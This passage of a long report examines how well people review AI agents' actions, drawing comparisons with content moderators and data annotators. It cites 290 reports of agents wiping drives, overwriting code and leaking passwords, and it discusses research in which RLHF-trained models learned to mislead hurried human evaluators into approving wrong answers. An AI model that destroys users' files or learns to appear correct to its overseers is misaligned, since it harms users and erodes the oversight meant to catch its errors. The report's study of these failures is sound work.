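| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | 2 hidden defects in 6 tasks | 39% | not applicable |
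| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology workers | 4 of 8 | 54% | 4% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 6% |

The volunteers, the technology workers and the people supervising the simulated day only had to judge the agent, and between a third and a half of what they saw was wrong. They caught 45% to 60% of the faults. Anthropic's testers and the people with compromised agents also had their own task to finish, as users of coding agents do every day, and they caught a much smaller share. The studies differ in too many other ways to separate the effect of divided attention from that of rarer faults, but a test in which people only review will probably overstate how many faults they would catch in normal use.

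### Prompts that users skip

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March, but neither figure measures how carefully they read the prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they are willing to refuse some things.

Users never see an approval prompt for many commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad as allowing any shell command, because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything a shell command can do. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

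Some users turn off the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, writes that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience. A catch rate measured on prompts therefore overstates the protection users have, because it leaves out actions that run without a prompt.

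*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited their agents' actions afterwards. Most of them found supervising agents demanding, even when the agents reduced their overall workload.

### When review fails and files are lost

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports include wiped drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords. They judged that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. A few reports fell into both groups.

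One of their examples is a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" that doesn't show what the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an even plainer example. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile the program, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". Instructions in another file determine what this command deletes. In one project it removes only files that the compiler can recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. The two prompts are identical, so even a reviewer who reads every word has to open the other file to tell them apart.

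The 290 reports can't be used to calculate a catch rate. People who refuse a dangerous command have little reason to report it and seldom do, so the collection contains many failures of review and few successes. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The reports are better evidence of how review fails. Clearer prompts might have helped in the 31 cases, but probably not in most of the 80, where the user had chosen not to see prompts.

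### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7 for severity. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode.

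These are shares of flagged sessions, which Anthropic's systems picked out because something looked wrong. Comparing the risk in ordinary use also requires knowing how often each kind of session gets flagged, which Anthropic's article does not report. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would appear in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and at least 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. If they flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would still look safer.

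Users had also chosen which mode to use. Auto mode was not yet the default, and Anthropic had advised against using it instead of careful review for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for work where errors could do the most damage, which would raise the manual figure even if they reviewed well. Auto mode users may have given their agents longer and more ambitious tasks, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Randomly assigning the two modes to users doing similar work would allow a fairer comparison than a larger sample of flagged sessions.

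## What happened when social media companies bought review in bulk?

Few companies yet hire people to review AI agents, but social media companies have hired thousands of moderators to decide which posts break their rules. Barrett (2020) reports in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a New York University study, that about 15,000 moderators covered Facebook and Instagram in 2020, and that most worked for outsourcing companies. At the time, users and software flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook alone.

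### A moderator's working day

According to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, a company usually writes guidelines and trains both its moderators and its classifiers (programs that automatically pick out suspect posts) before moderators see any posts. Posts that users report or classifiers flag then go into a queue.

In *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) describes the routine of a moderator he calls Miguel, who worked in Phoenix, Arizona, for Cognizant, one of Facebook's contractors. Posts reached Miguel in no particular order, so a racist joke could come just before a video of a murder. He decided whether each post broke the rules and, if so, which one. He spent less than 30 seconds on each post and reviewed up to 400 a day. He had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s.

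Facebook usually revised its moderation policy every other Wednesday and sent out smaller instructions almost daily through an internal news feed, which didn't show them in date order. After a mass shooting, managers might tell moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of the feed.

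Each week, Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions to audit. Another Cognizant employee, who earned $1 an hour more than he did, checked them, and Facebook's own staff checked some of the auditor's decisions. The audits gave him an accuracy score, with a target of 95%. Choosing the wrong reason for a correct removal counted as an error. Cognizant as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, but a moderator whose score fell below 95 could lose the job, and a handful of errors a week might be enough. Cognizant offered coaching first, though three former moderators said this was often a pretext for getting rid of people.

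Moderators had good reason to dispute every error marked against them. Clifford Jeudy, who worked for Cognizant in Tampa, Florida, told Barrett that he got about two thirds of his overturned. Some moderators in Phoenix waited for an auditor in the car park and threatened to beat him up, and the auditor began bringing a gun to work.

Escalation, meaning passing a hard case to someone with more authority, worked badly. Moderators said Cognizant's managers discouraged them from taking questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. Team leaders sometimes made up rules instead. One decided that pictures of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the person's skin.

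### Pay and pace

Conditions elsewhere were similar. The first three rows of the table draw on Newton and Barrett. The 2025 figures for India come from the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) and an article by the researchers it features, whose study is described below.

| Place | Pay | Pace | Accuracy target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dublin, 2017 | €12.98 an hour to start | 30–60 seconds an item, 600–800 items a shift | 98% |
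| Phoenix, 2019 | $28,800 a year | under 30 seconds an item, up to 400 items a day | 95% |
| Hyderabad, 2019 | about $3,300 a year to start | not given | not given |
| India, 2025 | not given | 15–20 seconds an item, about 1,500 items a shift | at least 95% |

At 1,500 decisions a week, the Phoenix salary comes to about 37 cents a decision. The median Facebook employee earned $240,000 a year.

Facebook told Barrett that its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take as long as they needed. Christopher Gray, the Dublin moderator whose figures appear in the table, remembered team leaders setting a daily number of items. Both accounts could be true if Facebook set only the accuracy target and the contractor decided how many people to assign to the queue.

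Workers in Nairobi told AlgorithmWatch that software counted their tasks per hour and scored their accuracy (*How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, 2026). The scores affected bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. When there was no work, the outsourcer put people "on the bench", on call without pay, sometimes for months. One moderator from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, had to judge posts about the war there. It was often hard to tell hate speech from news reporting, but the software applied the same speed and accuracy standards as for easy posts, and he said reviewers lost part of their bonuses as a result.

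### Why Indian moderators took the quicker decision

*To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025, *New Media & Society*) gives the clearest account of how targets change moderators' decisions. The researchers interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India at length about how they made decisions, and watched some of them work by screen-sharing.

*Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) describes a moderator who worked on live audio for an Indian platform. She could end a stream or remove a post in two steps, but de-ranking a post, which makes it less visible without deleting it, took four. She told the researchers she would never recommend de-ranking because it took too long. She skipped the items marked for de-ranking, so impersonations and similar posts stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with them. According to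 the University of Queensland, moderators on some platforms removed such posts altogether because that was quicker. Avoiding de-ranking to save time could therefore make moderation too lenient or too harsh.

Another moderator's supervisor had told her to make sure that none of the words the software highlighted in yellow remained on a profile. The software was supposed to flag possible problems so that she could judge whether the words were insults or jokes. The researchers watched her delete them without considering the context. The context would sometimes have been hard to check, because the tools that sort the queue often separate a post from the conversation around it.

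Moderators also condensed the guidelines into personal lists of dos and don'ts they could remember. This makes sense for someone with 20 seconds per item, but the lists favoured obvious violations. Human reviewers are most useful for the cases that aren't obvious.

The study is based on 16 interviews, so it can explain how pressure leads to bad decisions but can't measure how often it does. It has no comparison group of moderators with more time, and nobody re-checked the moderators' decisions. Laboratory experiments are better suited to measuring how time pressure affects errors. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, which reports separate fieldwork in India, also found that people bound by targets often had to decide within a few seconds. That fieldwork included 38 interviews with moderators and others in the industry.

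### What an accuracy score measures

An accuracy score measures how often an auditor agreed with a moderator on a sample of posts. Miguel pointed out to Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, his decision would count as correct.

Scoring moderators on agreement with the rulebook has a similar weakness. Under Facebook's rules in 2019, Miguel had to leave up a post saying that autistic people should be sterilised, because autism was not a "protected characteristic", but he would have had to remove the same statement about men. A moderator would therefore get full marks for leaving an abusive post online.

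The score is least informative about rare, serious cases. A policy manager at the Phoenix site said most of what moderators saw was very mild. Suppose one reported post in 1,000 is a credible threat of violence. A moderator who allows every such threat and gets everything else right is 99.9% accurate. A weekly audit of 55 posts would include one of these threats about three times a year, and the auditor would still have to recognise it.

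Such a small sample is also a harsh way to judge individuals. Three errors in 55 put a moderator at 94.5%, just under the target. If Cognizant calculated the score weekly, someone whose decisions auditors would uphold 98% of the time would miss the target by chance in about one week in ten. Someone whose true rate was exactly 95% would miss it in about half of weeks.

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculates that moderators reviewing three million posts a day would make 300,000 mistakes a day at that rate. Zuckerberg did not separate posts wrongly removed from posts wrongly left up, or explain how the company had measured the rate. It is close to the share of decisions that auditors marked wrong in Phoenix, so it may also measure how often auditors disagreed with moderators.

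More recent figures raise similar problems. Meta, formerly Facebook, reports in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content people post on Facebook and Instagram. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of every hundred billion is 100 million. To judge the reviewing, one would need to know what share of removals, rather than of all posts, were wrong.

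Meta also estimates how much of what people see on Instagram breaks its rules on nudity. That estimate rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the increase to better reviewer training and changes to how reviewers worked, which affected how they labelled the samples. Instagram may therefore have contained no more nudity than before.

### Injury, turnover and lost skill

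Many moderators have reported lasting psychological harm. The Phoenix auditor who carried a gun left after about a year, with diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and generalised anxiety. Doctors diagnosed severe PTSD in 140 former moderators from one firm, according to RMIT University's *The Repost* (2026). In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by US moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. The dispute between Meta and moderators in Nairobi was still going on in November 2026, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

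These injuries also make the reviewing worse, because people leave as they are becoming good at it. Most of the former moderators Newton interviewed had quit after about a year, and Barrett found that few seemed to last more than a year or two. If everyone stays a year and hiring is steady, half the workforce has less than six months' experience. New moderators in Phoenix got about four weeks of training and Gray got eight days in Dublin, which isn't long to learn the slurs, armed groups and political disputes of several countries.

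Some of those who stayed became less reliable. Moderators in Phoenix told Newton that colleagues had begun to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing, and one auditor tried to persuade people that the Earth is flat. Others smoked marijuana during breaks to get through the day. In Austin, Texas, moderators told Bloomberg News that many of them streamed films or listened to music to pay as little attention to the work as possible.

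Nobody has measured how many wrong decisions this caused. The accounts come mostly from former workers, some of whom were suing, and may describe worse conditions than were typical. Arun Chandra, who ran Facebook's outsourced operations, told Barrett that few moderators quit, but the company would not give a figure. Five workers told Newton they felt safe and supported, but Facebook had arranged his visit and their boss was sitting beside them.

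*The People Behind the Screens*, by UNI Global Union, calls for limits on moderators' exposure to harmful material and an end to productivity targets for the worst of it. If moderators stayed longer as a result, users would benefit too.

### Would it help to employ moderators directly?

Barrett wanted Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to employ their moderators themselves and to double their number. He argued that direct employees would get better medical care and a calmer workplace, and that doubling their number would give them time for difficult decisions. Chandra replied that outsourcing gave Facebook people who spoke dozens of languages, worked in nearly every time zone and could move quickly to a crisis, such as the unrest in Hong Kong. Barrett thought Facebook could hire its own staff around the world and could afford to do so, since it made a profit of $18.5 billion in 2019.

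His most telling example is Valera Zaicev, who reviewed Russian-language posts in Dublin. Zaicev first worked in Facebook's building, where he handled 60 to 80 items a day and could ask Facebook's specialists for help. He then moved to a building two miles away, where his target rose to 350 items a day and his supervisors often knew less about the region than he did. His time per item fell from about seven minutes to less than a minute and a half. Zaicev said that quality declined and that moderators under such pressure tended to leave up posts that perhaps should have come down.

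But Zaicev worked for the same outsourcer in both buildings. He lost time and expert help, so his experience is a better argument for providing those than for changing the employer. Barrett also accepts that violent material could harm moderators whoever employs them. Direct employment might still make expert help easier to get, because moderators wouldn't have a manager who was afraid of bothering the client.

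### Meta replaces moderators with AI

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors and more on advanced AI to enforce its rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the vendors include Accenture and that the new tools use large language models. Meta said it would use the systems only after they consistently outperformed its existing methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

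In early tests on posts soliciting sex from adults, the AI found twice as many violations as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught. But the improvement on sexual solicitation was much larger than average. Meta reported in November that, on average, its AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If people still get one case in ten wrong, a 13% reduction would leave the AI wrong in about one case in eleven.

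That is still an improvement, and the AI doesn't get tired or traumatised. But the comparison is with the reviewers Meta had. If they worked under the usual time targets, it doesn't show how the AI would compare with someone like Zaicev in his first year, when he had seven minutes and a specialist down the corridor.

By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, and the company planned to raise the share to more than 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The shift is expected to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta says the reason for it is quality.

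Meta also announced 8,000 job cuts in 2026, including some in the teams that deal with abuse and disinformation. RMIT University reports that a contractor in Dublin that does moderation and AI training planned to cut 720 jobs, and that TikTok planned to cut 300 there. Before the March announcement, Telus, an outsourcer in Barcelona, had already dismissed 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. A Spanish union has asked a court to cancel the dismissals, which it calls retaliation. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

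Several Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company was left with "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They said the AI misread nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get wrongly removed posts restored. Both these complaints and Meta's averages could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall but more in Burmese or Sinhala. Error rates for each language would help settle this, but Meta's statement gave only averages.

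APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that users there could be in physical danger if online abuse spreads unchecked. This has a precedent in Myanmar, where United Nations investigators concluded that Facebook had played a "determining role" in the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya. Human moderators were supposed to catch such abuse at the time, but Facebook had no more than a few who spoke Burmese.

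### How far the comparison with agents goes

A company that hired people to approve agents' actions could easily repeat the mistake with accuracy scores. If fewer than 5% of the actions were harmful, a reviewer who approved everything would meet a 95% accuracy target. Time targets would probably cause similar problems. Indian moderators chose whichever action took fewer steps, and for someone reviewing an agent's actions, that is normally approval, because refusing often means explaining what was wrong and waiting for the agent to try again. Hired reviewers would also know less than the user about the task's purpose, much like moderators who see a post without the conversation around it.

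People who review AI agents' actions are less likely than content moderators to suffer psychological injury, because commands and code are rarely distressing to read. The work may still be dull enough that people quit.

A shortage of reviewers affects social media and AI agents differently. A reported post usually stays online until someone reviews it, so having too few moderators leaves more harmful posts online. At an approval gate, the agent's action waits for review, so having too few reviewers slows the work and gives users a reason to switch the gate off. Platforms can also rely on millions of users to report what moderators miss, while there may be nobody else who sees an agent's mistake.

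The largest difference is in which mistakes can be corrected afterwards. Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing an explosion in the Vietnam War, and restored it after a public outcry. Posts wrongly left up are harder to remedy, because deleting them doesn't undo the views they have already had. In 2017 a video of a man in Thailand killing his baby daughter stayed on Facebook for about 24 hours and had some 370,000 views before it was deleted.

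With agents, too, the acceptable error rate depends on whether the action can be undone. Missing one bad edit in ten may be tolerable when a programmer can restore the file, but an appeal the next day can't restore a deleted database that has no backup or make a published password secret again.

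## Does low pay produce poor judgments in data annotation?

In data annotation, people label examples or rate a model's answers, and developers use the results to train or test AI models. An annotator might mark paragraphs as hateful or harmless to train a classifier to sort new ones. For chatbots and agents, annotators often choose the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until the reward model scores its answers highly. Unlike a moderator's wrong decision, which usually affects one post, a pattern of wrong labels can affect a model's answers to millions of people.

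Cheap annotation usually combines low hourly pay, payment by the item, little training and little time. Low pay on its own seems to explain only some poor judgments. Paying more helps when people can do better by working harder and have a reason to, but it doesn't make up for a lack of time, skill or evidence.

### From OpenAI's payment to a worker's wage

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcer with staff in Kenya. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for such text and later added the detector to ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, drew on contracts, payslips and interviews with four of the workers. Sama disputed some of the figures.

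| | TIME's investigation | Sama's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's payment to Sama, per hour | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Worker's pay after tax, per hour | $1.32–$2 | $1.46–$3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150–250 | 70 |
| Average time per passage | 2.2–3.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

Workers took home between 11% and 16% of what OpenAI paid by TIME's figures, and between 12% and 30% by Sama's. Sama said the $12.50 also covered offices, benefits, team leaders and the staff who checked the labels. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and left pay to Sama. A client that pays an outsourcer more can't assume the annotators will earn more.

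Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 1,000 words take about four minutes, which is longer than the average time per passage that the workers reported. They may have skimmed the long ones. But neither company has published the accuracy of the labels, so we can't tell from this contract whether low pay or haste made them worse.

Higher pay would not have solved every problem. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which a character's consent became ambiguous counted as sexual violence, and the document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

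### Does higher pay buy better work?

In a well-known experiment, Mason and Watts (2009) paid people to put shuffled traffic-camera photographs, taken two seconds apart, back in order, which is hard when traffic is slow. According to a Penn Gazette report on a lecture by Watts, each person received one of three pay levels without knowing about the other two. People on higher pay sorted more sets of photographs, but no more accurately.

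The Penn Gazette calls the extra money a bonus for accuracy, but Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe it as a fixed payment for each completed task. If they are right, the result isn't surprising. They point out that someone on a fixed payment earns more by handing in barely acceptable work and starting the next task than by taking care over the current one. Mason and Watts found that paying people for completing a quota produced better work, for less money, than paying them for each item. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers on several payment schemes and concluded that employers can use payment to trade quality for speed.

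Yin and colleagues tested bonuses that did depend on accuracy. Workers looked for five differences between two pictures and received a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents if they found all five. The size of the bonus had no detectable effect when it stayed the same for two pairs of pictures, but changing it between pairs did. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 did worse on the second pair than workers who stayed on 32, by 0.76 differences. Those whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 gained 0.30 relative to workers who stayed on 4. People seem to judge a payment against the one they just received, so cutting a rate may harm performance more than starting with a low one.

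*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) offers the best explanation of why such studies disagree. In the main experiment, 1,000 workers proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling mistakes for a base payment of 50 cents. Workers guaranteed an extra dollar found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who received only the base payment. Workers who could earn the dollar only by finding 75% of the mistakes that others found improved by the same amount, and their pay averaged $0.97 instead of $1.50. In a follow-up, a five-cent bonus had little effect.

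The threat of losing payment mattered about as much as the extra dollar. Requesters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace where the experiment took place, can refuse to pay for poor work. When the researchers guaranteed the basic payment to anyone who found at least one mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes.

Ho and colleagues then tried other tasks and compared the effect of a one-dollar bonus with the relationship between time and quality.

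| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Did an accuracy bonus help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofreading | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | Yes |
| Comparing pairs of images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Reading handwriting | No | Hardly, accuracy was already 95% |
| Transcribing accented speech | No | No, accuracy stayed near 75% |

The transcribers had plenty of room to improve, but trying harder probably wouldn't have helped them make out the remaining words. Reviewing an agent's command could resemble either proofreading or transcription. A bonus may help reviewers catch more by getting them to read carefully, but it will do little if they don't know what the command does.

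These experiments suggest that raising very low pay can improve work on tasks where effort makes a difference, and that tying pay to accuracy achieves the same improvement for less money. When nobody checks quality, paying more per item mostly leads workers to complete more items.

The experiments probably understate the long-term benefits of good wages. They lasted minutes and involved cents or a few dollars, so they don't measure how someone works after months on $1.32 an hour. They also assigned pay at random to people who had already signed up. That is the right way to isolate the effect of money on effort, but it leaves out how higher wages attract and keep people with better options.

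### When cheap labels cost more

A low price per label can also be misleading, because the buyer may have to discard many of the labels. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several. Crowd workers, people recruited online for small tasks, cost $40.98 per 100 examples. But the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, mainly for inattention, and still had to pay everyone. This raised the price per 100 usable examples to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students.

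The students were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English. The student group was too small for this difference to be reliable, and students are not specialists. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of pay from those of recruitment, supervision and attention, so it is better evidence for vetting annotators than for paying them well.

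Untrained people can still produce good labels when their judgments are combined. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2008 study in which combined judgments from non-experts matched the quality of experts' judgments on several language tasks. That result, which did much to popularise crowd work in AI research, depends on the non-experts making different mistakes.

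### Why agreement is not correctness

Companies usually check annotation by giving the same item to several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces mistakes that people make separately. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But when an item misleads most annotators, the majority is less accurate than one annotator alone. If each has only a 40% chance of getting the item right, the majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

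Researchers also measure how often annotators agree. The raw percentage can look impressive when one label is common. If two people each mark 10 of 100 passages as harmful, choosing at random, they will still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two annotators agree on 94 passages, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. But kappa, like moderators' accuracy scores, can be high when people share a mistake.

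In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that students' judgments of whether computer programs were correct correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with the programs' actual correctness (0.49). In a pilot study, the students had typically tried two or three simple tests on each program. People who check in the same way are likely to miss the same bugs.

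Planted questions can be used to check annotators' work, but someone has to decide the correct answers first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling interviews about vaccination, the researchers chose four test questions because earlier annotators had agreed strongly on them. Such questions are good for finding people who aren't reading, but they are easy by design, so passing them doesn't show that an annotator can handle hard cases. The "known" answer is also still a shared opinion. Tests for people who review AI agents' actions can be more objective because an engineer can establish, for example, whether a command would delete a shared file.

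Agreement is still useful when most people can find the right answer. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared 14 ways of motivating online workers. The two best made payment depend on other workers' answers, and one of them docked pay for disagreement. According to a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), each raised the average number of correct answers by almost 0.5, from 2.08. But paying for agreement also gives annotators a reason not to report something the others missed.

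### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Annotators can now hand the work to a language model, and early evidence suggested that many did. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical research. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and estimated that 33% to 46% of the 46 submissions came from a language model. Keystroke records gave the estimate some support, since the classifier flagged none of the five summaries typed without any pasting. But the researchers had chosen the task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

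The overall rate of AI-assisted work in online research appears to be much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their work on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies. The workers had used ChatGPT for 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1%), and the rate did not detectably increase between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

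This is stronger evidence than a classifier's labels for 46 summaries, but the true rate could be higher than 1%. The histories covered only ChatGPT, and about three quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month. People may also be more tempted to use AI in paid annotation for AI companies than in the average research study.

Velutharambath and colleagues asked 100 researchers about collecting written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed some that a language model seemed to have written. Such answers could still make up only 1% of the total, because a researcher who collects 200 answers would then expect two of them. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

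Better pay doesn't seem to stop workers from using AI. Veselovsky and colleagues paid about $15 an hour, and Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more likely on tasks with higher rewards. Workers also rarely lost pay for using AI. They were paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had banned AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay. Because a small group of workers accounts for most AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking signs of it for each worker across many studies.

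Although a chatbot's label may well be more accurate than a careless person's, two annotators who consult the same chatbot no longer give independent opinions. They will agree more often, even when the chatbot is wrong. If a developer uses their labels to test that chatbot, the test will miss the mistakes they copied from it.

### Skilled people with too little time

AI companies also recruit annotators with specialist knowledge, such as linguists and people with doctorates, but these jobs don't always pay well or allow enough time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* is based on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier, a subsidiary of the annotation company Scale AI, and its competitors. One British worker began at $15 an hour in December 2024. He did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25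 an hour. A former contractor in the United States alleges in a lawsuit that the company promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it.

Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch that an on-screen timer limited each task. If they needed longer, they could continue at a lower rate, but on some projects they received nothing if they didn't finish within the extra time. An American teacher with a doctorate said they faced getting no pay for two hours spent reworking a document because they had found only one of the two faults the system had flagged. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions. The interviews don't measure accuracy, but a timer like this rewards people for submitting an answer before they are sure of it.

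Evaluators in an experiment by Wen and colleagues made poor judgments under strict time limits, despite good pay. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. A language model had picked one of the answers and argued for it. The evaluators had three minutes for each decision and earned $3 if it was correct and $1.50 if it was wrong, equivalent to $30 to $60 an hour for continuous work.

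The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and most people can read only about 700 words in the three minutes the evaluators had. Even before the model underwent RLHF, the evaluators were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People working without a time limit had established the correct answers. Wen and colleagues didn't give their own evaluators more time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time, but three minutes was too short to check an answer against the whole text.

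#### Do models learn to exploit hurried judges?

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches a model to look right instead of being right. They trained models on three kinds of reward and measured how often people approved wrong outputs. Programmers had ten minutes for each program.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a text | Model of judgments made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
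| Questions about a text | Model of chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. With the reward in the first row, the evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The programming reward simulated a quick human check of the code, and the programs became harder to read. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

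Problems with the training set-up weaken these results as a warning about training on hurried approval. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, examined the code. The reward models for the questions weren't given the text, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. The code also cut the texts so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and a model trained this way can learn to argue persuasively but not to answer correctly.

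The three researchers repeated the training for the second row of the table with the full texts and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting its reward. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They did find that the experiment's code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions, and suggested that a tight limit on answer length might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

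Haste is also a poor explanation for the largest increase in the table, because that reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit. The model lacked the text needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Annotators who rate an agent's work from its final summary alone may have the same problem, even if they are well paid and have plenty of time.

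## How do pace, repetition and rare errors affect a reviewer?

People tend to miss more when they hurry, when they have been watching for a long time, and when what they are looking for is rare. Psychologists have studied these effects since the Second World War in radar operators, airport screeners, radiologists and volunteers looking at pictures on a screen. All three effects occur even when no machine recommends an answer.

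### Speed and accuracy

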